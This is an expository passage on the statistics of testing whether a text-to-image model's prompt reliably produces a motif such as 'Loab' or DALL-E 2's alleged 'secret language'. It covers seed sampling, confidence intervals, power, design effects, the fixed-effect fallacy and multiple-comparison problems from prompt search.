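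### When every seed gives much the same picture

New seeds do not always produce much variety. Harrington, Koepke and colleagues (2026), in *It's Never Too Late*, found surprisingly little variation when they repeatedly ran the same prompt in SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of Flux.1. Developers train such models to finish an image in very few steps, and *Manifold-Constrained Noise Optimization for Diverse Diffusion Sampling* (2026) reports that this speed can reduce variety between seeds.

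Slower models can have the same problem. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, made ten pictures for each of 1,000 simple prompts in three recent models. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different pictures a set contains. The score can range from 1 to 10 for ten pictures, and the three models scored between 1.6 and 1.9. The researchers trace much of this lack of variety to the first steps of generation, when one large component of the model's internal activity becomes nearly the same for every seed, so the overall layout settles too early for the noise to change it much.

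In other cases, the cause lies in the prompt. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) describes prompts for which Stable Diffusion 1.4 gives almost the same picture with every seed, and connects this to memorized training images. A measure of similarity between images from different seeds clearly separated these prompts from ordinary ones.

If a gaunt woman appears in 18 of 20 pictures, the prompt evidently produces her often. But if the model has little variety and the first picture had shown a cheerful man, he might have recurred just as reliably. To call the woman unusual, a tester still needs the comparison described earlier, which counts how often the first person from each of many similar prompts recurs.

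Similar pictures don't invalidate the count if the tester draws each seed independently, because each picture is then a separate sample of what the prompt can produce. The similarity is a problem only when someone treats 20 pictures from one prompt as evidence about other prompts.

### From a count to a range of possible rates

Independent seeds make it possible to calculate how much a count reveals. If the prompt produces the motif at a true rate *p*, the probability of exactly *k* hits in *n* pictures is

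*P(k hits) = C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>*

Here *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* pictures are the hits. This is the binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin.

The exact binomial interval, which gave the earlier range for six hits in 20, uses this formula in reverse. Its lower end, about 12 percent, is the rate at which six or more hits would have a 2.5 percent probability. Its upper end, about 54 percent, is the rate at which six or fewer hits would have that same probability.

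More seeds narrow the interval, but slowly. In each of these samples, 30 percent of the pictures show the motif:

| Hits | 95 percent interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 20 | 12% to 54% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

A tester needs about four times as many pictures to halve the width of the confidence interval. Ten seeds can show that a motif is neither extremely rare nor universal for a prompt, but they can't give a useful estimate of its rate.

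### What zero hits can rule out

The same method works if the motif never appears. The probability of no hits in *n* pictures is *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>*. For ten pictures, this probability is 2.5 percent when *p* is about 31 percent. Running Swanson's prompt ten times without seeing Loab therefore doesn't rule out that the prompt produces her in three pictures out of ten.

With zero hits, the interval's lower end is always zero, so a tester may put the whole 5 percent risk of error at the upper end. The upper limit for ten pictures then falls to 26 percent. For larger samples, this limit is very close to 3 divided by the number of pictures, an approximation called the rule of three. The rule works because *(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>* is approximately *e<sup>−np</sup>* when *p* is small, and *e<sup>−3</sup>* is about 0.05.

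| Pictures without a hit | Exact upper limit | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 20 | 14% | 15% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The rule also gives the number of seeds needed for a failed search to be strong evidence against a claimed rate. If Loab appears in about one picture in a hundred, as a believer claims, a skeptic needs about 300 new pictures to have a 95 percent chance of seeing her at least once. A failed search is evidence only about the prompt, settings and model version the skeptic used, and only if the person or program judging the pictures would recognize her.

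### How many seeds a comparison needs

Often the question is whether a prompt produces the motif more often than some baseline. The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. Suppose that a large set of comparable outputs puts the baseline at 5 percent, and the tester wants to notice if the suspect prompt's rate is 10 percent. The tester will call the result positive if the count has a p-value below 5 percent. The number of hits this requires, and the power of the test, depend on the number of seeds:

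| Seeds | Hits needed | Chance of a positive result if the true rate is 5% | Chance if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 50 | 6 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 10 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 16 | 4.4% | 86% |

With 20 seeds, the test would miss a real doubling of the rate seven times out of eight, so a negative result provides almost no evidence against the claim.

Researchers often aim for a power of 80 percent. An approximate formula gives the number of seeds needed, where *p*<sub>0</sub> is the baseline and *p*<sub>1</sub> the rate the tester wants to detect:

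*n = [(1.645 × √(p<sub>0</sub>(1 − p<sub>0</sub>)) + 0.842 × √(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>))) / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>)]²*

In the formula, 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 0.842 to the 80 percent power. For rates of 5 and 10 percent, the formula gives about 150 seeds. Because hits come in whole numbers, the exact power can be a few percentage points higher or lower, so 200 is safer. If the tester also has to estimate the baseline from a single control prompt with the same number of seeds, each prompt needs about 340 seeds.

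Large effects need far fewer seeds. If Swanson's prompt produced the woman 40 percent of the time and the baseline were 5 percent, seven seeds would be enough. Two or more hits in seven would occur about 4 percent of the time at the baseline rate and 84 percent of the time at the higher one. The tester should decide in advance what difference would matter, because detecting a rate only slightly above the baseline can take hundreds of pictures.

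In *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Liu and Chilton (2021) had two people compare 1,296 pictures in grids of nine that differed only in their seed. The raters marked enough pictures as clearly better or worse than the rest for the researchers to recommend trying several seeds, although the raters barely agreed on which pictures these were (kappa = 0.13). Nine pictures are enough to give a user an idea of what a prompt may produce, but a motif that appears in none of them is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 34 percent.

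### Four pictures from one request

Many services return several pictures per request, and ten requests with four pictures each may not give 40 independent results, because the service may treat each four as a set. Kwon and colleagues describe several methods that improve variety by making the pictures in a batch less alike during generation. Simonen and colleagues believe that Midjourney has some such mechanism, though its details are not public. With such a mechanism, if one picture in a set shows a gaunt woman, the others may be less likely to show one.

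Some services rewrite a user's prompt before generating pictures. If a service does this once per request and sometimes adds the word "haunting", that word will make Loab more likely in all four pictures from the request.

Suppose ten requests return four pictures each, and three of them give four Loabs while the other seven give none. Counting pictures gives 12 hits in 40, with an interval from about 17 to 47 percent, while counting requests gives three in ten, with an interval from 7 to 65 percent. The second interval is the right one because each request was in effect a single draw. The simplest solution is to make more requests and keep one picture from each, always from a position chosen beforehand, such as the top left.

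### Drawing the seeds and keeping all of them

The tester should choose seeds with a random-number generator, because some seeds favor certain layouts and styles. Seeds that a user already likes are a poor sample. *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* identifies 65 of 1,024 seeds for Stable Diffusion 2.0 that gave especially good pictures, and Li and colleagues improved object counts by using only the best-performing seeds. A person who has collected favorite seeds for portraits will get more portraits. The tester should also exclude the seeds that produced the original discovery, since they would only reproduce the same pictures.

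The range from which the program draws seeds is worth checking. Mächtle and colleagues found that the reference code for Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses only 100,000 different seeds. If a tester draws 200 at random, there is about an 18 percent chance that at least two are the same and will give the same picture. They also found that several popular programs can ignore part of a very long seed, so two different seeds produce identical noise. The tester should remove duplicates before judging any pictures.

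After that, the tester should count every picture. Suppose 20 seeds give four pictures of Loab and the tester throws away eight of the others because they are blurred or ugly. The rate rises from 20 to 33 percent, although the model has not changed. If a safety filter blocks some outputs, the tester should report how many, because gory pictures are more likely to be missing than pleasant ones. The tester should also fix the number of seeds in advance, since stopping as soon as the result looks good also produces false positives.

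### When the same seed does not give the same output

Even on a tester's own computer, the same seed may produce different noise depending on whether the program uses the main processor or the graphics card. Some hosted services, which run the model on a company's servers, don't let users set a seed. Others may accept one but change the model, safety filter or hidden instructions without notice, or rewrite the prompt differently each time.

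Small rounding errors can also change a model's output. Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the last digit. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A server that processes many users' requests together may add numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. In a language model, this can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks. Every later word depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may be completely different.

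This makes it difficult to verify a particular output from a hosted model. Someone who posts a strange answer may be telling the truth even if another user can't reproduce it with the same seed. Testing whether a motif recurs is less affected, because the tester needs many independent outputs and does not need to recreate any of them. But the service must generate each output afresh, and some systems save time by returning a stored answer to a repeated request.

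Unannounced changes are a greater risk, because the service may be updated between the suspect prompt's runs and the control runs. The tester can guard against this by running all the requests in random order, so that any update affects both kinds of prompt, and by recording each request's time and any version name the service provides.

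## Does the motif survive a change of wording?

Rerunning a prompt with new seeds can show how often it produces a motif, but not whether the motif depends on the exact wording. The best-known dispute over this question was about a few nonsense words that two researchers believed had stable meanings for DALL-E 2.

### The "secret language" of DALL-E 2

Writing in DALL-E 2's pictures usually came out as gibberish. Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, argued that this gibberish was not random. They prompted for "Two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles", copied the strange words from the resulting picture and used them as new prompts. "Vicootes" produced pictures of vegetables, and "Apoploe vesrreaitais" produced birds. Repeating the experiment with the farmers produced "Contarra ccetnxniams luryca tanniounons", which seemed to mean bugs or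 pests. A string from a picture of two whales talking about food produced seafood. When they joined the birds string and the bugs string with the word "eating", some of the pictures showed birds eating bugs.

The paper gives only one rate, for the bugs string, which produced bugs or pests in about half of the pictures and mostly other animals in the rest. Daras and Dimakis call the birds string much more robust but give no count. They also acknowledge that the method does not always work, that some copied text gives random pictures, and that finding a robust string takes a lot of experimentation.

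Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, replied on Twitter that DALL-E 2 had no secret language, or at least that nobody had found one yet. Taken together, his tests and the original ones lead to a different conclusion for each string.

The birds string held up best. Felton (2022) reports in *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims* that Hilton got birds from it every time and conceded that "there's for sure something to this". But when Daras and Dimakis combined the string with various styles, it sometimes produced flying insects. They described the constant element as "something that flies", a looser motif than "birds". If they had specified "birds" beforehand, the insects would have counted as misses.

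Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, offers a possible explanation for the birds. The text encoder splits unfamiliar words into fragments learned from other words, and "Apoploe" shares its opening fragments with Apodidae and Ploceidae, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families. The model may have learned to connect these fragments with birds from the captions of bird pictures. Hilton's best guess was random chance, but Vice's *Image-Generating AI Keeps Doing Weird Stuff We Don't Understand* quotes him as adding that the string might look like a species' two-part Latin name. A tester could separate the effect of the fragments from the effect of looking Latin by comparing invented words that contain the same fragments with others that only look Latin. If only the first group produces birds, the fragments are responsible.

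The bugs string fared much worse. HotHardware's *An Image Generation AI Created Its Own Secret Language* reports that Hilton got sea-related things when he added "3D render" to it and grandmothers when he added "cartoons". A word that meant "bugs" should still give bugs in another style. However, the articles about his tests give no counts, and a string that produces bugs half the time will produce none in about 6 percent of sets of four pictures. Hilton's case would be stronger with a control that added the same words to "beetles", to check whether the style words tend to displace the subject. Even so, grandmothers have little to do with bugs, and the string was only weakly associated with bugs to begin with.

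Daras conceded that "Vicootes" means vegetables in some contexts and not in others. The whale string has the least support. Daras and Dimakis give it as "Wa ch zod ahaakes rea" in the paper and "Wa ch zod rea" on a web page, so even its spelling is uncertain. Hilton repeated the whale prompt until he got readable text, "Evve waeles", which he took for nonsense or a corruption of "whales". He concluded that Daras had been lucky with his own string.

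Daras replied that the vocabulary seemed robust in easy prompts but not in hard ones. He added that nonsense words would be a security problem even if they worked only one time in ten. He may be right that a 10 percent rate matters for security, but it is too low to support the claim that a string means "bugs". The dispute leaves one string with a strong association that has a plausible ordinary explanation, and three whose associations are weak, dependent on context or barely tested.

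### A prompt is a sample too

Daras and Dimakis tested particular strings but drew a conclusion about a vocabulary. Psychologists who study language call this kind of mistake the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy, after a 1973 paper by Herbert Clark. Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment behind it, which Clark took from Edmund Coleman.

Suppose people can spell nouns and verbs equally well on average. One experimenter believes that nouns are easier, picks some nouns and verbs at random, and tests many people on them. Her nouns happen to include several easy words, so she finds a statistically significant advantage for nouns. A colleague who believes the opposite picks different words and finds an equally significant advantage for verbs. Both results are correct for the words tested, and adding more people would only make them more significant.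 But neither is much evidence about nouns and verbs in general, because each experimenter treated a small sample of words as if it were the whole language.

In statistical terms, they treated a random effect as fixed. A factor is random if the tested cases are a sample from a larger set about which the researcher wants to draw conclusions. It is fixed if the conclusions apply only to the cases tested. With generated pictures, seeds take the place of people and prompts that of words. If Swanson's logo prompt produces Loab in 400 of 1,000 pictures, the tester has a precise rate for that prompt but has sampled only one prompt from the population of negated logos.

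Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, found the same problem in brain imaging. Of 100 experiments they reviewed, 63 used several stimuli, such as faces or words, and clearly called for conclusions about similar stimuli. Standard analyses treat the stimuli as fixed. In simulations with moderate differences between stimuli, allowing for those differences reduced the standardized effect by an average of 17 percent when 16 people saw 64 stimuli, and by 67 percent when 64 people saw 16 stimuli. Running a few prompts with hundreds of seeds resembles the second case, with the prompts as the stimuli. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, calculated that in extreme cases the false-positive rate can be at least ten times the intended rate.

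Rewording a prompt can greatly change a language model's accuracy. Ball and colleagues gave GPT-4 lists of 15 fruits and asked how many times "mango" appeared. The model was right 61.2 percent of the time when the question came before the list and 88.6 percent when it came after. Each figure comes from 500 trials, so the usual margins of error are only about 4 and 3 percentage points, respectively. These margins cover random variation under one wording. The researchers point out that they are only a lower limit on the uncertainty about the task itself, since neither wording is a more valid version of the question.

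Other work suggests that sensitivity to wording is common but not universal. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 language models on 39 tasks with many paraphrased instructions and found that the wording changed both the models' scores and their ranking. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent across four wordings of a multiple-choice test. A tester can't know in advance whether a motif will depend on the wording.

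A report should therefore make clear which question it answers. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second has a wider confidence interval, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. Similarly, tests of "these 20 prompts produce Loab more often than those 20" and "negated logos produce Loab more often than other negated prompts" can give very different p-values on the same pictures.

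### Drawing paraphrases from a stated population

To make a claim about rewordings, the tester first has to define which rewordings count, specifically enough for someone else to draw new examples. "English phrases of three to eight words that negate a logo showing a skyline and an invented company name" is specific enough, while "prompts like Swanson's" is too vague. The tester could write 10 phrases for a skyline, 5 for a logo and 20 invented names, which combine into 1,000 prompts, and have a program pick 20 at random. Choosing the 20 by hand would let the tester favor wordings that sound eerie.

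Researchers produce rewordings in several ways. *MetaLogic* (2025) uses 800 pairs of image prompts that are equivalent under a law of logic, such as the rule that "a cat and a dog" means the same as "a dog and a cat". This controls meaning tightly but covers only a narrow range of wordings. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026) had the language model Qwen3 14B write up to ten versions of each of 222 questions, with instructions to vary the wording but keep the meaning and expected answer. The model repeatedly failed on two questions, so the researchers rewrote those by a fixed rule and reported doing so. This method is convenient, but it samples only wordings that Qwen3 14B tends to write. Asking 20 people who have never heard of Loab to put the same request in their own words would produce a more natural range.

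Someone also has to check that each rewording keeps the original meaning. Messing requires all wordings used in an evaluation to have the same task, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. For pictures, the list would include the subject, the style, the mood and whether the prompt mentions a person. Two people can compare each rewording with the original and reject any that changes the request. They should do this before anyone generates a picture, because a tester who has seen the results may find reasons to reject the rewordings that failed.

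Nobody can paraphrase a nonsense string like "Apoploe vesrreaitais", so the tester can instead place it in a random selection of ordinary sentences, such as "a watercolor of … on a table", and put the word "bird" in the same sentences as a control. If "bird" gives birds in 95 percent of the pictures and the string does so in 90 percent, the string works nearly as well as the real word. If the string drops to 20 percent while "bird" stays at 95, its association with birds depends on the context. Hilton's tests were a small, informal version of this design.

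An image service can also undo the tester's changes in wording by rewriting the prompts. DALL-E 3 expands short prompts by default, so *MetaLogic* began each one with an instruction to use it without adding detail. If the service shows the rewritten prompt, the tester should save it with the picture.

### Crossing prompts with seeds

The safest design for pictures is to run every prompt with every seed. With 20 prompts and 50 seeds, the results form a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each seed. A row full of Loabs indicates that the prompt tends to produce her, and a column full of Loabs indicates that the seed does.

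Using the same seeds for every prompt matters because a new seed can change a picture more than a new style term does, as Mächtle and colleagues found. If each prompt had its own seeds, a few seeds that tend to produce portraits could make one wording look better than another. With shared seeds, all the prompts benefit equally, so most of this luck cancels out when the tester compares them.

For estimating the overall rate, using a new seed for every picture is slightly better than sharing seeds, because 20 pictures that start from the same noise are not fully independent. Crossing seeds with prompts matters less for text, since sharing a seed does little to make answers to different prompts alike.

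### Why 1,000 pictures can be worth 64

*Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) tests an image-generation method on 20 prompts with 50 seeds each and averages the scores. The average is a sensible summary, but these 1,000 pictures contain less information about prompts in general than they would if each came from a different prompt.

Several pictures from one prompt can give less evidence than the same number from different prompts. How much less depends on the intraclass correlation, *ρ* (the Greek letter rho), which measures how similar pictures from the same prompt are in whether they show a motif such as Loab. At 0, knowing the prompt doesn't help predict whether a picture shows her. At 1, each prompt produces her always or never. Suppose 10 percent of all pictures show her and *ρ* is 0.3. If one picture from a prompt shows her, the chance that another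 picture from the same prompt does too is 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37 percent.

The variation between pictures then has two parts. A share *ρ* comes from differences between prompts, and the remaining 1 − *ρ* comes from differences between pictures with the same prompt. With *k* prompts and *m* pictures for each, averaging reduces the first part by a factor of *k* and the second by a factor of *k* × *m*:

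*relative variance of the average = ρ/k + (1 − ρ)/(km) = [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / (km)*

For *km* independent pictures, it would be 1/(*km*). The factor in square brackets is called the design effect. It shows how many times larger the variance is than it would be with independent pictures:

*design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ*

With 50 pictures per prompt and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.3, or 15.7. Dividing the 1,000 pictures by 15.7 gives an effective sample size of about 64, which means the correlated pictures carry as much information as about 64 independent ones. If Loab appears in 10 percent of the pictures, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.9 percentage points, while the correct margin is about 7.4.

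More seeds can't fix this. In the example, differences between prompts contribute 0.3/20, or 0.015, of the total 0.0157, and only more prompts can reduce that part. The same is true of Messing's more elaborate formula, which also covers judges and temperature settings.

| Prompts | Seeds per prompt | Pictures | Effective sample size if *ρ* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 54 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
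| 20 | 500 | 10,000 | 66 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 769 |

A tester who can generate 1,000 pictures should therefore use many prompts with a few seeds each, unless the claim concerns one particular wording. The design effect can also be used to calculate how many pictures a test needs. Detecting an increase from a known baseline of 5 percent to 10 percent took about 150 independent pictures. With 10 seeds per prompt and *ρ* = 0.3, the design effect is 3.7, so the test needs 150 × 3.7, or about 555 pictures, from 56 prompts.

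The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real one depends on what the tester measures. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 answers from each model to each of 10 prompts. The prompt accounted for 36 percent of the variation in how original the ideas were but only 4 percent of the variation in how many there were. Models also differed in how they reacted to the same prompt. If those reactions are counted as prompt effects and the overall differences between models are left out, *ρ* is about 0.82 for originality and 0.31 for the number of ideas. One model's 1,000 answers would then be equivalent to about 12 independent ones for originality and 32 for the number of ideas. These *ρ* values are probably higher than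 they would be for pure paraphrases, because some prompts added an example or asked the model to play a creative character.

### Eight suspect prompts and one exception

The following hypothetical results show how pooling the pictures can mislead. A tester runs eight suspect prompts and eight controls with 25 seeds each:

| Prompts | Hits for each prompt | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect | 22, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 | 36 of 200 (18%) |
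| Control | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 14 of 200 (7%) |

If the tester treats the 400 pictures as independent and shuffles their labels, the suspect group gets 36 or more of the 50 hits in only about 0.1 percent of shuffles. That looks like strong evidence that prompts of the suspect kind produce Loab more often.

But if the claim is about a kind of prompt, the tester should shuffle whole prompts, keeping each prompt's 25 pictures together. There are 12,870 ways to choose which eight of the 16 prompts to call "suspect", few enough for a program to try them all. The suspect group gets at least 36 hits in 2,619 of them, so the p-value is about 20 percent. All 2,619 put the prompt that had 22 hits in the suspect group, where it lands half the time by chance.

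Suppose the same 36 hits were spread evenly across the suspect prompts, as 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4 and 4. Pooling the pictures would give the same p-value as before, because the totals are the same. But every suspect prompt would now have more hits than every control. Only one of the 12,870 arrangements would do as well, so the p-value from comparing prompts would fall below 0.01 percent.

The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, shows the same problem. The eight suspect prompts have hit rates from 4 to 88 percent, with a variance of about 0.081. Random variation between seeds would account for only about 0.003 of this, which leaves 0.078 for real differences between prompts. The variance among pictures from the same prompt averages 0.080, so *ρ* is 0.078 / (0.078 + 0.080), or about 0.5. The 200 suspect pictures thus carry only about as much information as 16 independent ones. An estimate of *ρ* from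 eight prompts is very uncertain, and this one depends almost entirely on a single prompt.

Without the exceptional prompt, the suspect group has 14 hits in 175 pictures, or 8 percent, which is close to the controls' 7 percent. There is therefore little reason to think that this kind of prompt favors Loab, but the exceptional prompt is worth a closer look. The tester could rerun it with new seeds to test a claim about that wording alone.

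Matching can make a comparison more sensitive. Schuurman (2011) summarizes a reply to Clark by the psychologist Jeroen Raaijmakers, who argued that researchers often match their words carefully instead of drawing them at random, which greatly reduces the bias Clark described. A tester could pair each suspect prompt with a control that differs only in the minus sign, then randomly swap the labels within each pair. Eight pairs allow 256 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.4 percent. Even with matching, results from eight hand-picked pairs are weak evidence about negated prompts that the tester did not consider.

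### Estimating the size of the effect

The bootstrap estimates how large the difference in hit rate between suspect and control prompts might be, which a p-value doesn't show. It treats the tested prompts as a stand-in for the population they came from. A program draws eight suspect prompts at random from the eight in hand, allowing repeats, and does the same for the controls. Each time it draws a prompt, it includes all of that prompt's pictures. It then computes the difference in hit rate, repeats the process several thousand times and takes the middle 95 percent of the differences as a confidence interval.

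In the example, the observed difference is 11 percentage points. Treating the pictures as independent gives an interval from about 5 to 17 points, while the bootstrap over prompts gives one from about −1.5 to 32. In roughly a third of the bootstrap draws, the prompt with 22 hits does not appear, and the average difference falls to one point. In others it appears three or four times, and the difference is much larger. Bootstrap intervals tend to be too narrow with so few prompts, so the real uncertainty is probably greater still.

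A mixed logistic model uses a formula to separate the effect of the suspect kind of prompt from the peculiarities of individual prompts and seeds. It is called mixed because it contains both fixed and random effects:

*log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × suspect + u<sub>prompt</sub> + v<sub>seed</sub>*

*P* is the chance that a picture shows the motif, and *P* / (1 − *P*) is the odds. "Suspect" is 1 for suspect prompts and 0 for controls, so *a* sets the rate for a typical control and *b* is the effect of interest. Each prompt has its own deviation *u* and each seed its own deviation *v*. In the model, each kind of deviation follows a bell curve around zero, with a width estimated from the data.

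Suppose a typical control prompt produces Loab 7 percent of the time, or odds of about 0.075. If *b* is 0.69, a typical suspect prompt has twice those odds, or a rate of about 13 percent. If the prompt deviations have a standard deviation of 1, a control prompt one standard deviation above the average has a rate of 17 percent, and one equally far below has a rate of about 3 percent. When prompts vary this much, it takes many of them to distinguish the effect of *b* from a lucky selection.

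The model can use all the pictures and allow for shared seeds, but it makes stronger assumptions than shuffling. A bell curve poorly describes seven prompts with rates between 4 and 16 percent and one with 88 percent. For small tests like this one, shuffling whole prompts is simpler and safer.

A recent dispute about mathematical reasoning shows how much the choice of analysis can matter. An earlier study, GSM-Symbolic, made 50 variants of each of 100 school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers. It reported that 25 language models did worse on the variants and concluded that they lacked genuine reasoning ability. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models with a mixed logistic model that gave each problem its own difficulty. They first fitted this separately to each language model's results, but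 some fits failed, so they switched to 2,000 bootstrap resamples, drawing whole problems with all their variants. Only 8 of the 20 language models showed a statistically significant change, even before correcting for multiple tests.

They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems. Adding a term for number size removed the significant effect in half of the remaining cases. Paraphrases of an image prompt can also differ consistently from the original, for example by all being longer or gloomier. A tester can measure these properties and add them to the model, but 20 prompts leave room for only one or two such terms.

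## How does searching through many prompts change the odds?

The calculations so far assume that the tester chose the prompt and the motif before seeing the outputs. But viral claims usually begin with prompt search, in which someone tries many prompts, settings or models and reports whatever gave a striking result. Swanson found Loab through such a search, and its length is unknown.

Suppose a user tests 500 prompts and counts a result as significant if its p-value is below 0.001. If none of the prompts has any effect, each still has a 0.1 percent chance of a false alarm. The chance of no false alarms across all 500 is 0.999<sup>500</sup>, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance of at least one. If the user then posts only the prompt that produced the false alarm and its p-value, readers will think they are looking at a one-in-a-thousand event.

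Grids of four pictures create a similar illusion. If a motif appears in 5 percent of pictures, and the four pictures are independent, it appears in all four with probability 0.05<sup>4</sup>, or in about six grids per million. If it appears in 20 percent of pictures, it fills about 1,600 grids per million. A base rate four times as high produces 256 times as many full grids, so even moderately underestimating the base rate can make an ordinary grid seem extremely unlikely.

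### Counting the chances to find something

To correct for a search, a tester has to know how many chances there were to find something. Prompts are the easiest to count, if someone kept a list. Daras and Dimakis don't report how many strings they tried in DALL-E 2, so the birds string could have been the best of five or 500.

Motifs are harder to count, because nobody writes down the ones that did not appear. A user who notices four gaunt women might have been just as struck by four one-eyed men or four drowned cities. If there are 200 such motifs, each with a base rate of 5 percent, the chance that one of them appears in all four images of a given grid is about 1 in 800, compared with 1 in 160,000 for a motif named in advance. Someone who makes 100 grids has about a 12 percent chance of seeing this at least once.

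The same counting problem arises in physics, where *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar"* (2021) argues that the significance calculation for a claimed new particle should cover every test the claimants performed and every test they would have performed if the data had been different. The claimants multiplied their p-value by 5 to allow for the range of masses they searched, but the comment computes a factor of about 12. Even this factor leaves out their choice of datasets and statistical tests, because their analysis plan is unknown.

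Settings and models multiply the number of combinations, so ten prompts, five guidance scales and four models make 200. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes how researchers who use language models to label or generate data can end up searching this way. If the first prompt shows no effect, they may reword the instructions, change the output format, adjust the temperature and rerun until a result is significant. Kosch (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, compares this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses of the same data until one gives a small p-value.

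Searching through prompts can inflate results without any intent to deceive. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) compared embedding models' published benchmark scores with the same models' scores across a range of prompts. Most published scores were above the median for their prompts. The paper points out that a developer may report the prompt that worked best during development.

A flexible definition adds more chances to find a match. A user who decides only after seeing the pictures whether a woman without red cheeks counts as Loab is choosing between several tests by their results. Of the rules for Loab described earlier, the loosest gave almost 400 times as many hits as the strictest.

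### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester can also raise the chance of a false alarm by making more pictures until the p-value is small enough. Suppose the base rate is 10 percent and the tester makes pictures in batches of 20, up to 100. After each batch, the tester computes a p-value for all the pictures so far and stops if it is below 5 percent. That takes 5 hits in 20 pictures, 8 in 40, 11 in 60, 14 in 80 or 16 in 100. If the suspect prompt's true rate is also 10 percent, this procedure gives a false alarm about 10 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for a single test after 100 pictures.

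A tester who kept checking forever would certainly get a false alarm eventually, though it might take a very long time. Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026) explain in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* that the most extreme result reached by repeated checking grows extremely slowly with the amount of data. False alarms from repeated checking are therefore a modest problem at the very strict threshold that particle physicists use and a more serious one at lower thresholds.

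Deciding the number of seeds in advance avoids the problem. A tester who wants to keep checking can use an e-value, which works like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis at odds that are fair if that hypothesis is true. To compare a base rate of 10 percent with a suspected rate of 30 percent, the tester multiplies the capital by 0.3/0.1, or 3, for each hit and by 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, for each miss. If the true rate is 10 percent, the capital stays the same on average, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 0.78 is about 1.

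The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. Six hits in 20 pictures bring the capital to 3<sup>6</sup> × 0.78<sup>14</sup>, or about 22, so the tester could stop there and reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level. The guarantee holds only if the base rate is known and the tester chose the suspected rate in advance. It also covers only one prompt, so a user who tries 500 prompts and reports the one with the most capital still needs to correct for the number of prompts tried.

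### Thousands of users and one post

Suppose a motif appears in 5 percent of images, and 10,000 people each make 100 four-image grids. Each person would post any grid in which all four images contain the motif. Among the million grids they make, about six should meet that condition by chance. The people who post them are telling the truth, and even one who kept a perfect log and corrected for all 100 of their own grids would get a p-value of about 0.06 percent. That correction doesn't account for the nearly 10,000 other people who saw nothing unusual and had no reason to post.

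The person who posts can't correct for this, because the correction depends on how many other people were making pictures, what would have struck them and whether they would have posted it. Honesty and careful records don't help, because the selection happens between users. But a reader can run the posted prompt with new seeds. The motif and the prompt are then fixed in advance, so the earlier million grids no longer affect the odds.

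Particle physicists faced this problem in the 1960s, when they searched for new particles by looking for bumps in graphs. As Grosso and colleagues recount, Arthur Rosenfeld estimated in 1968 that his field was producing at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. Physicists measure the size of a bump in standard deviations, written *σ*. A 4*σ* bump arises by chance about once in 32,000 attempts, so Rosenfeld expected several every year, along with hundreds of 3*σ* bumps. He advised theorists to wait for nearly 5*σ* and told experimenters to treat anything smaller as a reason to repeat the experiment. With 100,000 potential bumps a year, a 5*σ* bump would arise by chance only about once every 35 years.

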